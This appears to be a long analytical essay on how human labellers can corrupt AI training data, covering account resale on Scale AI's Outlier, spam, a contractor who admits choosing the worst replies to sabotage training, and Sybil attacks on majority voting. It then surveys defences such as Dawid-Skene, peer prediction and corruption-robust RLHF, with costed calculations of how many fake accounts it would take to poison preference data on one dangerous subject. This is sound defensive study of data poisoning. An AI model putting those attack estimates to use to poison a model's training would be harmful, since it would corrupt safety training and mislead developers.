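Accounts on AI labelling platforms have resale value because pay depends on where the worker lives. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, bases its rates on what is customary in each country. A worker in Kenya can therefore earn more through a Canadian or Italian account than through one from a low-wage country. Scale's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

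AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* is an investigation of this trade in accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Its reporters tried to buy an Outlier account that, according to the seller, paid $35 an hour. They paid the $70 he asked for and then another $30, but refused when he asked for $50 more, and they never received an account. Another trader offered access to an Indian account for $25. These are asking prices, and the failed purchase suggests that some sellers make their money by cheating buyers and may have no accounts to sell.

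The evidence for account renting is better. The reporters posed as an account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya discussed the job with them. One said a Canadian owner already gave him 50%, and he showed the reporters an account he had used the week before. Another showed them images from his work on an Italian account. If the $35 rate were real, a 40% to 50% share would be $14 to $17.50 an hour.

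A person who rents an account has a good reason to work carefully. The worker with the Canadian account told the reporters that poor work gets accounts suspended, which would end his income. His labels might be as good as the owner's, or better if the owner knew less about the subject. But the platform has checked the wrong person's identity, and a developer that wants Canadians' opinions may be getting someone else's. Renting an account doesn't require one person to run several accounts, and it doesn't indicate that the renter wants to harm a model.

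AlgorithmWatch has less evidence about people who run many accounts. An organiser of workers in Kenya said that Outlier had blocked 40 accounts of his. He also described himself as a project lead at Remotasks, Scale's other labelling platform, which had left Kenya, so his statements warrant some caution. If the number is right, one person controlled 40 accounts that Outlier counted as separate people.

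Whether that would distort the data depends on who did the labelling. Forty workers who each used their own judgement would still give 40 opinions. If the organiser told them what to answer, or did the work himself, a majority vote among those accounts would reflect only his opinion. He seems to have wanted the pay, but someone trying to sabotage the data could use the same arrangement.

Buying accounts might not cost a saboteur much. One seller eventually demanded $150 from reporters for an account, and 40 accounts at that price would cost $6,000. But the real price is unknown because that seller delivered nothing, and the buyer would also need the accounts to survive long enough to submit useful amounts of data.

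AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up do the work themselves, and whether the trade could give malicious people access to sensitive material. Outlier didn't answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that it monitors behaviour for fraud, and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people.

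Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake accounts. After its reporters alerted Meta, the company removed about 40 groups and pieces of content and said it was still investigating. The labelling companies ban the resale of accounts and say they have safeguards against it.

The number of accounts can't be inferred from the number of groups, because the same seller may post in many groups and never deliver. Business Insider also saw internal documents in which Scale described years of trouble with fraudulent and duplicate accounts. These documents are better evidence than the Facebook posts that people held several accounts, because they come from the company that had to deal with them.

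Ukoh (2026), in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, writes that Outlier froze thousands of accounts after TikTok videos publicised ways for Nigerian freelancers to get around its location rules. The article is commentary, not an investigation, so the number is uncertain. The freelancers it describes wanted better-paid work, and some were experienced annotators who had disguised their locations for months without attracting attention. Stricter identity checks are the usual response, but Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, reports that they have led to privacy complaints in Europe, which Scale rejects.

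### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an *Inc.* magazine investigation that illustrates what can happen when a supplier grows faster than its checks. Scale's Bulba Experts programme was supposed to use people with specialist knowledge to help train Google's AI. Internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 described a flood of spam, including gibberish, false information and explanations written by ChatGPT.

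Former workers told *Inc.* that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients asked for. One, who had managed a queue of work, said the team in charge of assignments once sent 800 spammers to their project. Many contributors reportedly got paid for nonsense because there were too few reviewers to catch them. Some whom Scale caught came back by disguising their location.

Returning after a ban is a weaker form of the Sybil problem, because a person who replaces one banned account with another still has only one account at a time, and so only one vote on each item. But it shows that removing an account doesn't always remove the person, and a patient saboteur could return the same way.

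Scale called the article inaccurate and said it had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. Its claim about the safeguards could be true even if everything the former workers said is also true, because they described the submissions Scale received and paid for, not the data it delivered. Settling the matter would require examining a sample of the delivered data. Gibberish is much easier to remove than false information in a specialist subject, so a filter might catch most of the spam and still miss the most harmful errors.

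Scale AI's own files might also have helped a saboteur. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the company kept project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider reviewed 85 of them, thousands of pages in all, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Some documents could also be edited. An outsider could have used the manuals to write answers that looked right to reviewers, or changed instructions that honest workers then followed.

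Honest workers produce bad labels too, so a developer that finds many wrong labels can't assume that spammers wrote them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* includes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median wage was $15 an hour. About 87% said they regularly received tasks without enough training for them. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so it may have attracted people with complaints.

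### Contractors who used AI to train ChatGPT

OpenAI also relies on outside contractors. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) describes how hundreds of them work. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard, reads a real conversation with ChatGPT, summarises what the user wanted, and then rates and criticises several possible replies.

A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that employers had fired several contractors on OpenAI projects for having AI do their work. According to an internal document, these projects can include more than ten thousand people. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter. They said they had felt no joy in the work and "just needed a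 little boost".

That person is much more like a spammer than a saboteur. The cheating may still have affected the model, because people are paid to provide judgements that a model can't. The size of the effect is unknown, since dismissal figures include only the people reviewers caught.

Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI training. Mercor said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. If it does so consistently, its contractors who use AI run a greater risk than the Prolific workers who got paid even when the instructions banned AI.

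It is difficult to confirm that a contractor used a chatbot. People who review other contractors' work are told to judge the overall pattern rather than use AI detectors, which are unreliable. Scale had earlier advised supervisors on the Google project to use one of these detectors, ZeroGPT. Either approach can lead a company to dismiss an honest contractor whose writing resembles a chatbot's, so the number of dismissals isn't an accurate count of cheats.

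### A contributor who chose the worst replies

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies. The contractor said they sometimes chose the worst response because they wanted to sabotage training, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. They doubted that it mattered much, since hundreds of other people were rating prompts too.

The contractor is the first person discussed here to describe intending to harm a model. The account is anonymous and rests on the contractor's word, and Cox reports no examination of their labels. It is good reason to think that sabotage by paid contributors happens, but one person who volunteered for an interview can't show how often.

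The contractor's doubt seems reasonable for the kind of sabotage they describe. Suppose that 300 people label equal numbers of pairs and that everyone else labels them correctly. A reversed label cancels a correct one, while a random label adds nothing on average. If the saboteur reverses half of their labels and chooses the rest at random, the net support for the better replies falls from the equivalent of 300 people to

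299 − 0.5 = 298.5,

a loss of 0.5%. The developer would be unlikely to notice any difference in the model.

The loss would be much larger if the same person concentrated on one subject. Project Lily's contractors choose their own tasks, so someone might be able to do this if they can see the subject beforehand. Nothing in Cox's account suggests that the contractor tried it.

Other contributors may feel similarly about the work. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. Resentment might lead a few of them to give bad answers deliberately, but many people dislike what their employer does and still do the job properly.

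A developer could try to estimate how many contributors deliberately give wrong answers. The list method that Sehgal and colleagues used to study AI help would also work for this, and no contributor would have to confess individually, but it would need a very large sample. With about 2,000 respondents, their estimate had a margin of error of roughly 4.5 percentage points, so a survey of that size couldn't distinguish a platform where 2% of contributors were saboteurs from one that had none.

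## Why more votes do not help when identities are free

The contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst replies doubted it mattered, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That reasoning depends on each person having one vote. Someone who can open any number of accounts can outnumber the honest raters. If the developer then asks for more ratings per item, the attacker's accounts will supply most of those too.

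### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate people

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network gives the same job to several computers so that one bad machine can't ruin the result. This precaution fails if they all belong to the same attacker.

In Douceur's model, an honest computer receives messages over a shared network and has to work out how many separate parties sent them. It sees only the identities that the parties present. An honest party presents one identity, while a dishonest party may present many. Douceur makes the setting easy for the defender by assuming that every message arrives, encryption works and nobody can jam the network. An attack that succeeds under these assumptions is therefore a serious problem for real networks.

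If nobody can vouch for the newcomers, the honest computer has to test them. It might send each identity a puzzle that takes a lot of computing and accept those that answer in time. The weakest honest participant must be able to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass ρ tests in the same time and present ρ identities. For example, an attacker with thirty times the computing power can present thirty identities. A harder puzzle would lower that number only by shutting out honest people with slow computers.

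Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle, then use the same computer for the next, collecting identities indefinitely. An entrance exam on a labelling platform has the same weakness, because one person could sit it forty times in a month. Making all applicants sit it at the same hour would stop that, but would be hard to arrange for a worldwide workforce that joins a few people at a time.

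Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones makes the problem worse. If a newcomer needs ten identities to vouch for it, an attacker who gets ten through the test can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur also shows that an attacker with no more power than the weakest participant can exploit honest members who run their tests at different times. The attacker presents a different identity to each group of ten members, and each group vouches for the one it tested. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker gains 100 identities.

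Douceur concludes that a large system needs a trusted authority to tie each identity to one party. The authority may be explicit, such as a company that issues certificates, or implicit, as when a network identifies its members by their internet addresses and so relies on the organisations that hand them out. Douceur warns that an unrelated change to such a mechanism can undermine a system's security. A volunteer project that counts email addresses takes the same kind of risk, since its security depends on how easy email providers make it for one person to open several accounts.

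Commercial labelling platforms have a central authority, because they can check documents and control payments, so Douceur's impossibility result doesn't apply to them directly. But the result shows only that an authority is necessary, not that any particular one is good enough. A document check ties an account to a person on the day of the check, but someone else may do the work later, as the Kenyan worker who rented a Canadian's account did. Open projects that check no documents are much closer to the setting Douceur described.

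### Three raters and a majority vote

The formula given earlier for OpenAssistant's reviews applies to any platform that picks three raters at random for each item and follows the majority. An attacker with a tenth of the accounts would decide 10% of items with one rater each but only 2.8% with three, so the extra votes do help. The next table extends the calculation to more raters and shows how many accounts the attacker needs against 1,000 honest people with one account each.

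| Attacker's share of accounts | Accounts needed | Items won with 3 raters | With 5 raters | With 7 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 429 | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 1,500 | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |

More raters protect the data while the attacker holds less than half of the accounts, but help the attacker once that share passes half. If accounts are free, nothing keeps the attacker below half, and the developer also pays for the extra votes.

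Voting can require a lot of extra computation well before that point. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta analysed projects that split a large computation among volunteers' computers. If a fifth of the volunteers were saboteurs, using majority voting to reduce the error rate to one in a million would make the computation take more than 32 times as long. That figure is for calculations with one right answer, which every honest computer would return.

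Honest people who judge harmful replies often disagree, so some of them will choose the answer an attacker wants. Suppose each honest rater has a 20% chance of doing so. With no attacker, that answer would win 10.4% of three-person votes. With an attacker who holds a tenth of the accounts, it wins 19.1%. The attacker adds 8.7 percentage points, about three times the 2.8 that the simple formula gives, because one false vote needs only one honest mistake to make a majority.

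Winning votes can also make false accounts look reliable. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with eight questions and five workers, three of them Sybil accounts that mostly copy one another. One honest worker answers six questions correctly but agrees with the majority on only two. One Sybil account also answers six questions and agrees with the majority on all of them, although only two of its answers are correct. A platform that removed workers who often disagreed with the majority would lose this honest worker and increase the attacker's share of the accounts.

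### When contributors choose their own tasks

The majority-vote formula assumes that the platform decides who rates what. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), instead let workers find and accept tasks themselves. A requester could ask for several workers on each task. CloudResearch's *Workers are Telling me they Cannot Take my Study. Why Not?* explains that a worker ID could accept a given task only once, but this rule couldn't stop one person with two accounts from voting twice.

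When workers choose their own items, an attacker needs only two accounts to decide any item with three raters, provided they arrive before honest workers fill two of the places. If 100 items concern one dangerous subject, two quick accounts could decide all 100. Under random assignment, an attacker with 111 accounts among 1,000 honest ones would decide about three.

Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014), identify the same weakness and suggest routing workers to particular tasks. They add that a requester needs enough active tasks that a worker is unlikely to return to the same one. In a job with five open items, for instance, an account that completes four randomly assigned items has an 80% chance of reaching a particular item the attacker is targeting.

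An attacker's chance of winning a vote also depends on what share of the accounts available when the platform assigns the item are false. Fifty false accounts among 1,000 honest ones would win 0.7% of three-person votes if everyone were equally likely to be picked. If only 50 honest people are online at night and all the false accounts are waiting for work, the attacker would win half of the votes. A platform could reduce this risk by drawing raters from the whole pool and waiting for them to log in, but results would take longer.

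Random assignment protects less against real people who have agreed to help an attacker. In studies with 1,140 Mechanical Turk workers, Lasecki and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use one task to recruit people to attack another. A significant portion were willing to contribute, though some refused. Recruits don't need to know their assignments in advance if they have agreed on a rule, such as always marking refusals on a certain subject as more harmful.

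Assigning subjects to workers at random does not help much when only one worker votes on each comparison, as with the choices between replies in Anthropic's 2022 collection. It would have stopped a worker from concentrating on one subject, but there would still have been no other votes to outweigh that worker's labels.

### Voting rules that make extra accounts useless

A developer could instead look for a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to open a second account. Economists call a rule false-name-proof if no voter gains by casting extra votes under other names, whatever the other voters do. Simple majority voting is not false-name-proof, since a second vote can turn a tie into a win.

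In 2008, Vincent Conitzer worked out which voting rules are false-name-proof, meaning that no voter can gain by casting extra votes under false identities. His theorem, restated in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025), covers rules that treat all voters alike, treat all options alike and never make a voter worse off for voting. With two options, every such false-name-proof rule has a fixed probability p of ignoring the votes and tossing a fair coin. Otherwise, it picks the option that all voters prefer, or tosses a fair coin if they disagree.

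To prove this for two options, A and B, let P(x, y) be the probability that A wins when A has x votes and B has y.

1. Voting must never hurt, so one more vote for A can't lower A's chance: P(x + 1, y) ≥ P(x, y).
2. Once A has at least one vote, the person who cast it must not gain by casting another, so P(x + 1, y) ≤ P(x, y) whenever x ≥ 1.
3. Together, these mean that every vote for A after the first changes nothing. The same argument applies to B.
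4. If both options have at least one vote, then P(x, y) = P(1, 1). The rule treats the options alike, so this must be 1/2.

The rule can respond only to a unanimous result. It also needs the coin flip, since Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no deterministic rule can meet the conditions, even if it only has to discourage voters from repeating the same vote.

For a choice between two model replies, the best of these rules sets p to zero, and it still performs very badly. If 99 raters call the refusal safer and one disagrees, the developer tosses a coin. If each honest rater independently prefers the refusal with probability 0.9, a single rater gets the pair right 90% of the time, but three raters under this rule get it right 86% of the time and twenty only 56%. The rule makes extra accounts pointless, but a developer worried about sabotage would gain almost nothing from it, because a saboteur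 with one account can still turn any otherwise unanimous verdict into a coin toss.

It wouldn't stop spammers either. The theorem concerns voters who care which option wins, whereas spammers want to be paid. If a platform pays for each rating, a second account may get a spammer more paid work under any voting rule.

Developers also usually train a model on all the comparisons together instead of holding a separate vote on each pair. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labellers lie to move the resulting model towards their own preferences. In the worst case, a single labeller who overstates one preference can make an existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. The paper also proves that a method that never rewards lying can't guarantee k labellers more than 1/k of the average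 benefit that the best model would give them.

These results concern lies told by real, separate people, so perfect identity checks wouldn't remove the problem. The worst cases are also extreme. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each labeller's preferences separately and taking the median, which under further assumptions leaves labellers little to gain from lying. But this works only if each person is counted once. If an attacker adds ten accounts with identical preferences to a pool of nine honest labellers, the attacker's chosen preferences become the median.

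### What a price per account changes

Opening an account usually takes some money or effort, which considerably weakens the impossibility result. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that each person's first vote is free and each additional vote costs c, expressed as a fraction of the value of winning. If an extra vote costs $100 and winning is worth $1,000 to the attacker, c is 0.1.

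Their best rule for two options still accepts a unanimous result. Otherwise, an option that leads by t votes wins with probability

min(1, 1/2 + ct).

A tie must give each option a probability of 1/2. Each vote beyond a tie can raise the leading option's chance by at most c, the cost of an extra vote, or someone would find it worth buying. The rule adds exactly c for each vote of the lead until the chance reaches 1, so no other false-name-proof rule of this kind can follow the voters' preferences more closely. When c is 0.15, an option that leads by five votes to two is chosen 95% of the time.

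With only three raters, an extra vote must cost the attacker a lot for the result to mean much. Let c be that cost as a fraction of what the attacker would gain by winning. At c = 0.1, a two-to-one result gives the leading reply a 60% chance of winning. Always following the majority is safe only if c is at least 1/2, because one more vote can turn a tie into a certain win.

Large votes are much easier to protect. Wagman and Conitzer prove that as the number of voters grows, the chance that their rule picks the true majority's choice approaches 1, because close results become rare. This no longer holds if people with the same aim can share the cost of extra votes. If each extra vote costs c = 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring option A, then with enough voters, the best rule that also resists such groups picks the minority's choice at least 40%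 of the time.

Unlike a vote in this model, an account on a labelling platform lets its owner rate many times. If an account costs a and survives for 500 ratings, each vote costs a/500. The attacker also benefits from buying in bulk. Suppose 1,000 honest people each have one account and the platform assigns three random raters to each of 10,000 items.

| False accounts | Items won | Cost per item won |
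|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 11 | 1.8a |
| 40 | about 43 | 0.9a |
| 111 | about 280 | 0.4a |
| 429 | about 2,160 | 0.2a |

An attacker needs two accounts assigned to the same item to win it, so doubling a small number of accounts nearly quadruples the number of items won. The cost per item won keeps falling until the attacker holds about 39% of all accounts. Charging for each account therefore defends better against a lone amateur than against a well-funded group, although the group also has to keep hundreds of accounts from being noticed.

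How a platform assigns tasks can matter more than the price of an account. If it assigns them at random, an attacker facing 1,000 honest accounts would need about 1,580 false ones to win 200 of 300 comparisons on one dangerous subject, but two may be enough if contributors choose their own tasks. At $150 per account, the price one seller asked of AlgorithmWatch's reporters, the false accounts would cost roughly $238,000 in the first case and $300 in the second.

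The platform's payments for ratings may even cover the attacker's cost of an extra identity. If each rating earns 30 cents more than it costs to produce, a $150 account pays for itself after 500 ratings, and most of those ratings can be honest.

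## What can be recovered from agreement patterns, trusted checks and payment rules

A simple vote treats each item separately and counts every account equally. The same accounts usually rate many items, so a developer can also use their pattern of agreement to estimate which accounts are reliable. The developer can also check some items itself, tie pay to the answers, or train the model in a way that limits the effect of bad labels. Each approach has mathematical guarantees, but few of them hold when one person can control many accounts.

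### Estimating each rater's errors

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), their model has been widely used for crowdsourcing ever since. It gives each rater an error table, which records how often the rater says "harmful" when a reply is harmful and how often when it is safe. The developer could work out the probable labels from the tables, or count up the tables from the labels, but knows neither. The algorithm therefore starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables.

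Suppose that Ann and Ben rate ten replies honestly and make one mistake each, while Cal reverses every label.

| Replies | Truth | Ann | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Safe | Harmful |
| 5 | Harmful | Safe | Harmful | Safe | Safe |
| 6–9 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Harmful | Safe |
| 10 | Safe | Safe | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

The majority labels eight of the ten replies correctly. It gets replies 5 and 10 wrong, where Ann and Ben disagree and Cal has the deciding vote. The algorithm starts with the majority's labels and compares each rater's labels with them. Ann matches four of the five replies in the "harmful" group and all five in the "safe" group. Ben matches all five in the "harmful" group and four of the five in the "safe" group. Cal matches one in each group.

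The algorithm then uses these tables to reconsider the labels. On reply 5, Ann said safe, Ben said harmful and Cal said safe. If the reply is harmful, the chance of those three answers is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it is safe, the chance is 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Because the harmful and safe groups are the same size, reply 5 is four times as likely to be harmful as safe. The same calculation makes reply 10 four times as likely to be safe. All ten labels are now right, and new tables would put Ann's and Ben's accuracy at 90% and Cal's at zero. Cal is now the most useful rater, because Cal is always wrong and the algorithm can reverse Cal's labels. The full method keeps the probabilities instead of rounding them to labels, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

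*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that the result is a weighted vote. A rater who is right with probability p on harmful and safe replies alike gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). This weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, zero for one who answers at random, and −2.2 for one who is wrong 90% of the time. The method is therefore well suited to filtering out spammers who answer at random.

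### Two camps that fit the data equally well

The example has a second solution. Reverse all ten labels, and suppose that Cal is always right while Ann and Ben are wrong nine times out of ten. For any one reply, the model puts the probability of the observed answers at

P(harmful) × ∏ P(answer of rater i | harmful) + P(safe) × ∏ P(answer of rater i | safe).

Swapping "harmful" and "safe" throughout, including in every error table, only changes the order of the two terms. Both solutions therefore fit the data equally well, and more ratings from the same people can't distinguish them. The algorithm found the true one only because it started from a majority vote and most of the raters were honest. If Cal opens two more accounts and copies the same answers into them, the initial majority vote is wrong on all ten replies. The algorithm then settles on the false solution and treats Ann and Ben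 as the saboteurs.

Breaking the tie requires information from outside the ratings. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) applies a model of this kind to chatbot users who label replies as safe or unsafe. It assumes that the larger group of replies is the safe one, since any decent chatbot is safe more than half the time. In Ilagan's simulations, this worked well even when most users were trolls, provided the trolls were consistent. The assumption is less reliable for red-team data, because contributors are trying to produce harmful replies. It doesn't help with preference data if the platform shows each pair in random order, since "first" is then the right answer as often as "second".

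Trusted labels show more directly which of the two solutions is true. The solutions disagree about every reply, so a single label from a reviewer who never errs would be enough. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, a majority of three checks would pick the true solution 97% of the time.

Trusted labels don't fix the model's other weakness, which is that it assumes raters' errors are independent given the true label. Accounts that copy one another violate this assumption, and the algorithm counts each copy as independent evidence. Suppose a saboteur labels 95% of items correctly, lies on the 5% that concern one subject, and submits the same answers from three accounts. Each account gets a weight of 2.9, for a total of 8.8. An honest rater who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.4, so six who agree with one another total only 8.3 and are outvoted. On checks spread over all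 subjects, the three accounts would score about 95%. To detect the sabotage, the developer would need a separate error table for the targeted subject and enough trusted labels on that subject to estimate it.

### When reliable raters are a minority

A small number of trusted ratings can do more than choose between two camps. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider n raters and n items, where each item has an unknown quality between 0 and 1. A manager wants to pick out the best fraction β of the items. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent.

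The other raters may do almost anything. They can collude, know exactly how the reliable raters behave, and base each answer on all the ratings so far. But they can't choose their items, because the manager assigns those at random, and they can't adapt to the manager's own ratings, which come last.

If α is below one half, some trusted ratings are necessary, because the attackers could copy the reliable raters' habits exactly but apply them to the items in a shuffled order, so that a bad item gets the ratings of a good one. The two groups would then be equally consistent, which is the Ann and Cal problem with more raters.

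Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm uses the fact that reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best and so form one large cluster. If a fraction α of the raters are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, or five if a fifth are reliable. The manager can test each cluster against a few ratings of their own and keep the best. Two raters rarely rate the same items, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. It fills in the missing ratings by looking for a table with few distinct patterns. It also limits how many items each rater can place in the top group, because otherwise a spammer who gave top marks to half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who approved of only a tenth.

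The theorem says that with at least 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the true best, provided that the numbers of ratings are at least of the order of

- 1 / (β α³ ε⁴) from each worker, and
- log(1 / (αβε)) / (β ε²) from the manager.

The number of ratings required from the manager and from each worker does not grow with the size of the collection. The manager's number is close to the smallest possible, but the workers' number is very large. With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, and ignoring constant factors, the manager must give about 160 ratings and each worker about 19,500. Even the prolific contributors to Anthropic's red-team collection averaged only about 620 attacks. Steinhardt and colleagues think the workers' number can probably be reduced, and the formula they hope for would give about 57.

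False accounts reduce α, the share of raters who are reliable. If 1,000 reliable raters face 1,500 false accounts, α is 0.4, and 4,000 false accounts lower it to 0.2. In the theorem's setting, where the number of items grows with the number of accounts, this drop raises the number of ratings needed from the manager only from about 160 to 200, but the number needed from each worker rises eightfold. The guarantee therefore holds even when most accounts are false, which is impossible with a simple vote. But the algorithm needs a value for α in advance, and a platform where accounts are free cannot safely choose one.

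The guarantee also applies to average quality, so a small number of bad items can get through. If the manager selects 10,000 items and ε is 0.01, 100 of them can be worthless without violating the theorem, and a saboteur who needs only fifty planted examples could succeed. Even achieving an ε of 0.01 takes about 124,000 trusted ratings with the same α and β.

### Paying raters by comparing their answers

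Peer prediction is a family of rules that pay raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, meant for questions where nobody can look up the truth. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of customers who review a plumber. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one 15%, and customers believe beforehand that 80% of plumbers are good. The platform pays a reviewer only if their report matches another customer's: $1.54 if both are positive and $2.62 if both are negative.

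A customer who got good work believes there is a 0.87 probability that another customer would be satisfied. Reporting good work therefore earns an expected 0.87 × $1.54 = $1.34, while a false complaint earns an expected 0.13 × $2.62 = $0.34. A customer who got bad work expects $1.60 from telling the truth and $0.60 from lying. In both cases honesty pays a dollar more, as long as the other customer is honest. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

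Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always complains, every report matches and everyone earns $2.62, compared with an average of about $1.40 under honesty. Constant praise also pays more than honesty, at $1.54, and in both cases the platform learns nothing about the plumber.

Jurca and Faltings respond by comparing each report with at least four others and paying the most for agreeing with all but one of them. Real services sometimes fail, so a perfectly uniform set of reports is suspicious and earns less. They also prove that when more than half of the raters collude, no payment rule can make honest reporting each colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders report. In their simulations, resisting collusion cost almost nothing while fewer than a third of raters colluded, but the cost rose exponentially above that.

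One person with many fake identities is a separate case, because such a person cares only about the total pay. Payments can be designed to make honesty the most profitable policy even for someone who controls all but one of the reports. The cost again grows exponentially once the fake identities pass half of the total. The result also assumes that each identity has its own experience of the service. That is reasonable if every account must hire a plumber before rating one, but not if someone reads a single chatbot reply and rates it from thirty accounts.

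Later mechanisms use reports from several tasks. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes one in which the platform pays raters for the information their reports share with a peer's. A simple rule of this type pays 1 when two raters agree on the same item and deducts 1 when their answers to two different items match. Raters who always say "harmful" earn 1 − 1 = 0. If half the items are harmful and honest raters are right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of shared items and match on 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.32 on average.

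But this rule also pays accounts for agreement that isn't based on harm. Colluders who call a reply harmful whenever it is longer than average agree on every shared item and match on about half of the unrelated ones, which earns them 0.50. One person running several accounts can do the same without discussing it with anyone. If the platform pairs accounts at random and length has nothing to do with harm, the false accounts earn more than honest ones once they make up 39% of all accounts.

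Some designs try to detect collusion from their own estimates of worker accuracy. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) points out that if all workers give the same answer to every task, its statistical model wrongly estimates their accuracy at about 99% after 100 tasks. The paper therefore adds a warning signal that cuts the workers' scores to zero when the estimates look too perfect. Colluders who choose answers by a rule based on length would produce a natural-looking mixture of answers and might not trigger the signal.

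These rules all work through pay, which a spammer cares about but a saboteur may not. In the plumber example, a lie costs its author about a dollar, so 200 false reports would cost about $200.

### What real workers did

Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction on Mechanical Turk in *Trick or Treat* (2014). Each player secretly received a sweet from a house that gave out mostly M&M's or mostly gummy bears, then told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check the claims, so he paid each player by comparing them. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round.

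| Payment rule | Pay for coordinated answers | Pay if all are honest | Games that settled on coordinated answers | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | About 46% on M&M's | At most 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Best outcome is a three-to-one split | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | $0.90 | Under 5% | None |
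| Uniform answers pay badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round. Under the first rule, only about 15% did. The last two rules in the table stopped players from settling on uninformative answers but didn't make them honest. Many seem to have tried one answer after another because the payments were too complicated to work out. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proves that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, but given these results, such a proof doesn't show that workers will reach that equilibrium.

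Peer prediction may work better on a labelling platform than it did in this experiment. Reporting a sweet takes no effort, but judging two long replies does, and a flat payment gives a spammer no reason to read them. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction suits tasks where honesty takes much more effort than scheming. The flat-pay players also never saw anyone else's answers, so payment wasn't the only difference between the groups. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites another study in which uninformative answers did not appear to be a problem.

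Players who couldn't communicate learned to coordinate within 20 rounds. Contractors in a group chat could agree on an answer before they started, and one person with three accounts could submit the same answer from each without coordinating with anyone.

### Training on preferences that someone has corrupted

Developers can also change how the model learns from raters' data instead of how they manage the raters. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker sees the whole dataset and then arbitrarily changes a share ε of it, including both texts and labels. The developer knows ε but not which items were changed.

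The method fits a reward model, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that the model explains best, and refits on those, repeating until the fit stops improving. It then collects all the reward models that explain the data almost as well and trains the language model to score well even under the least favourable of them. This prevents the language model from exploiting scores that rest on little evidence.

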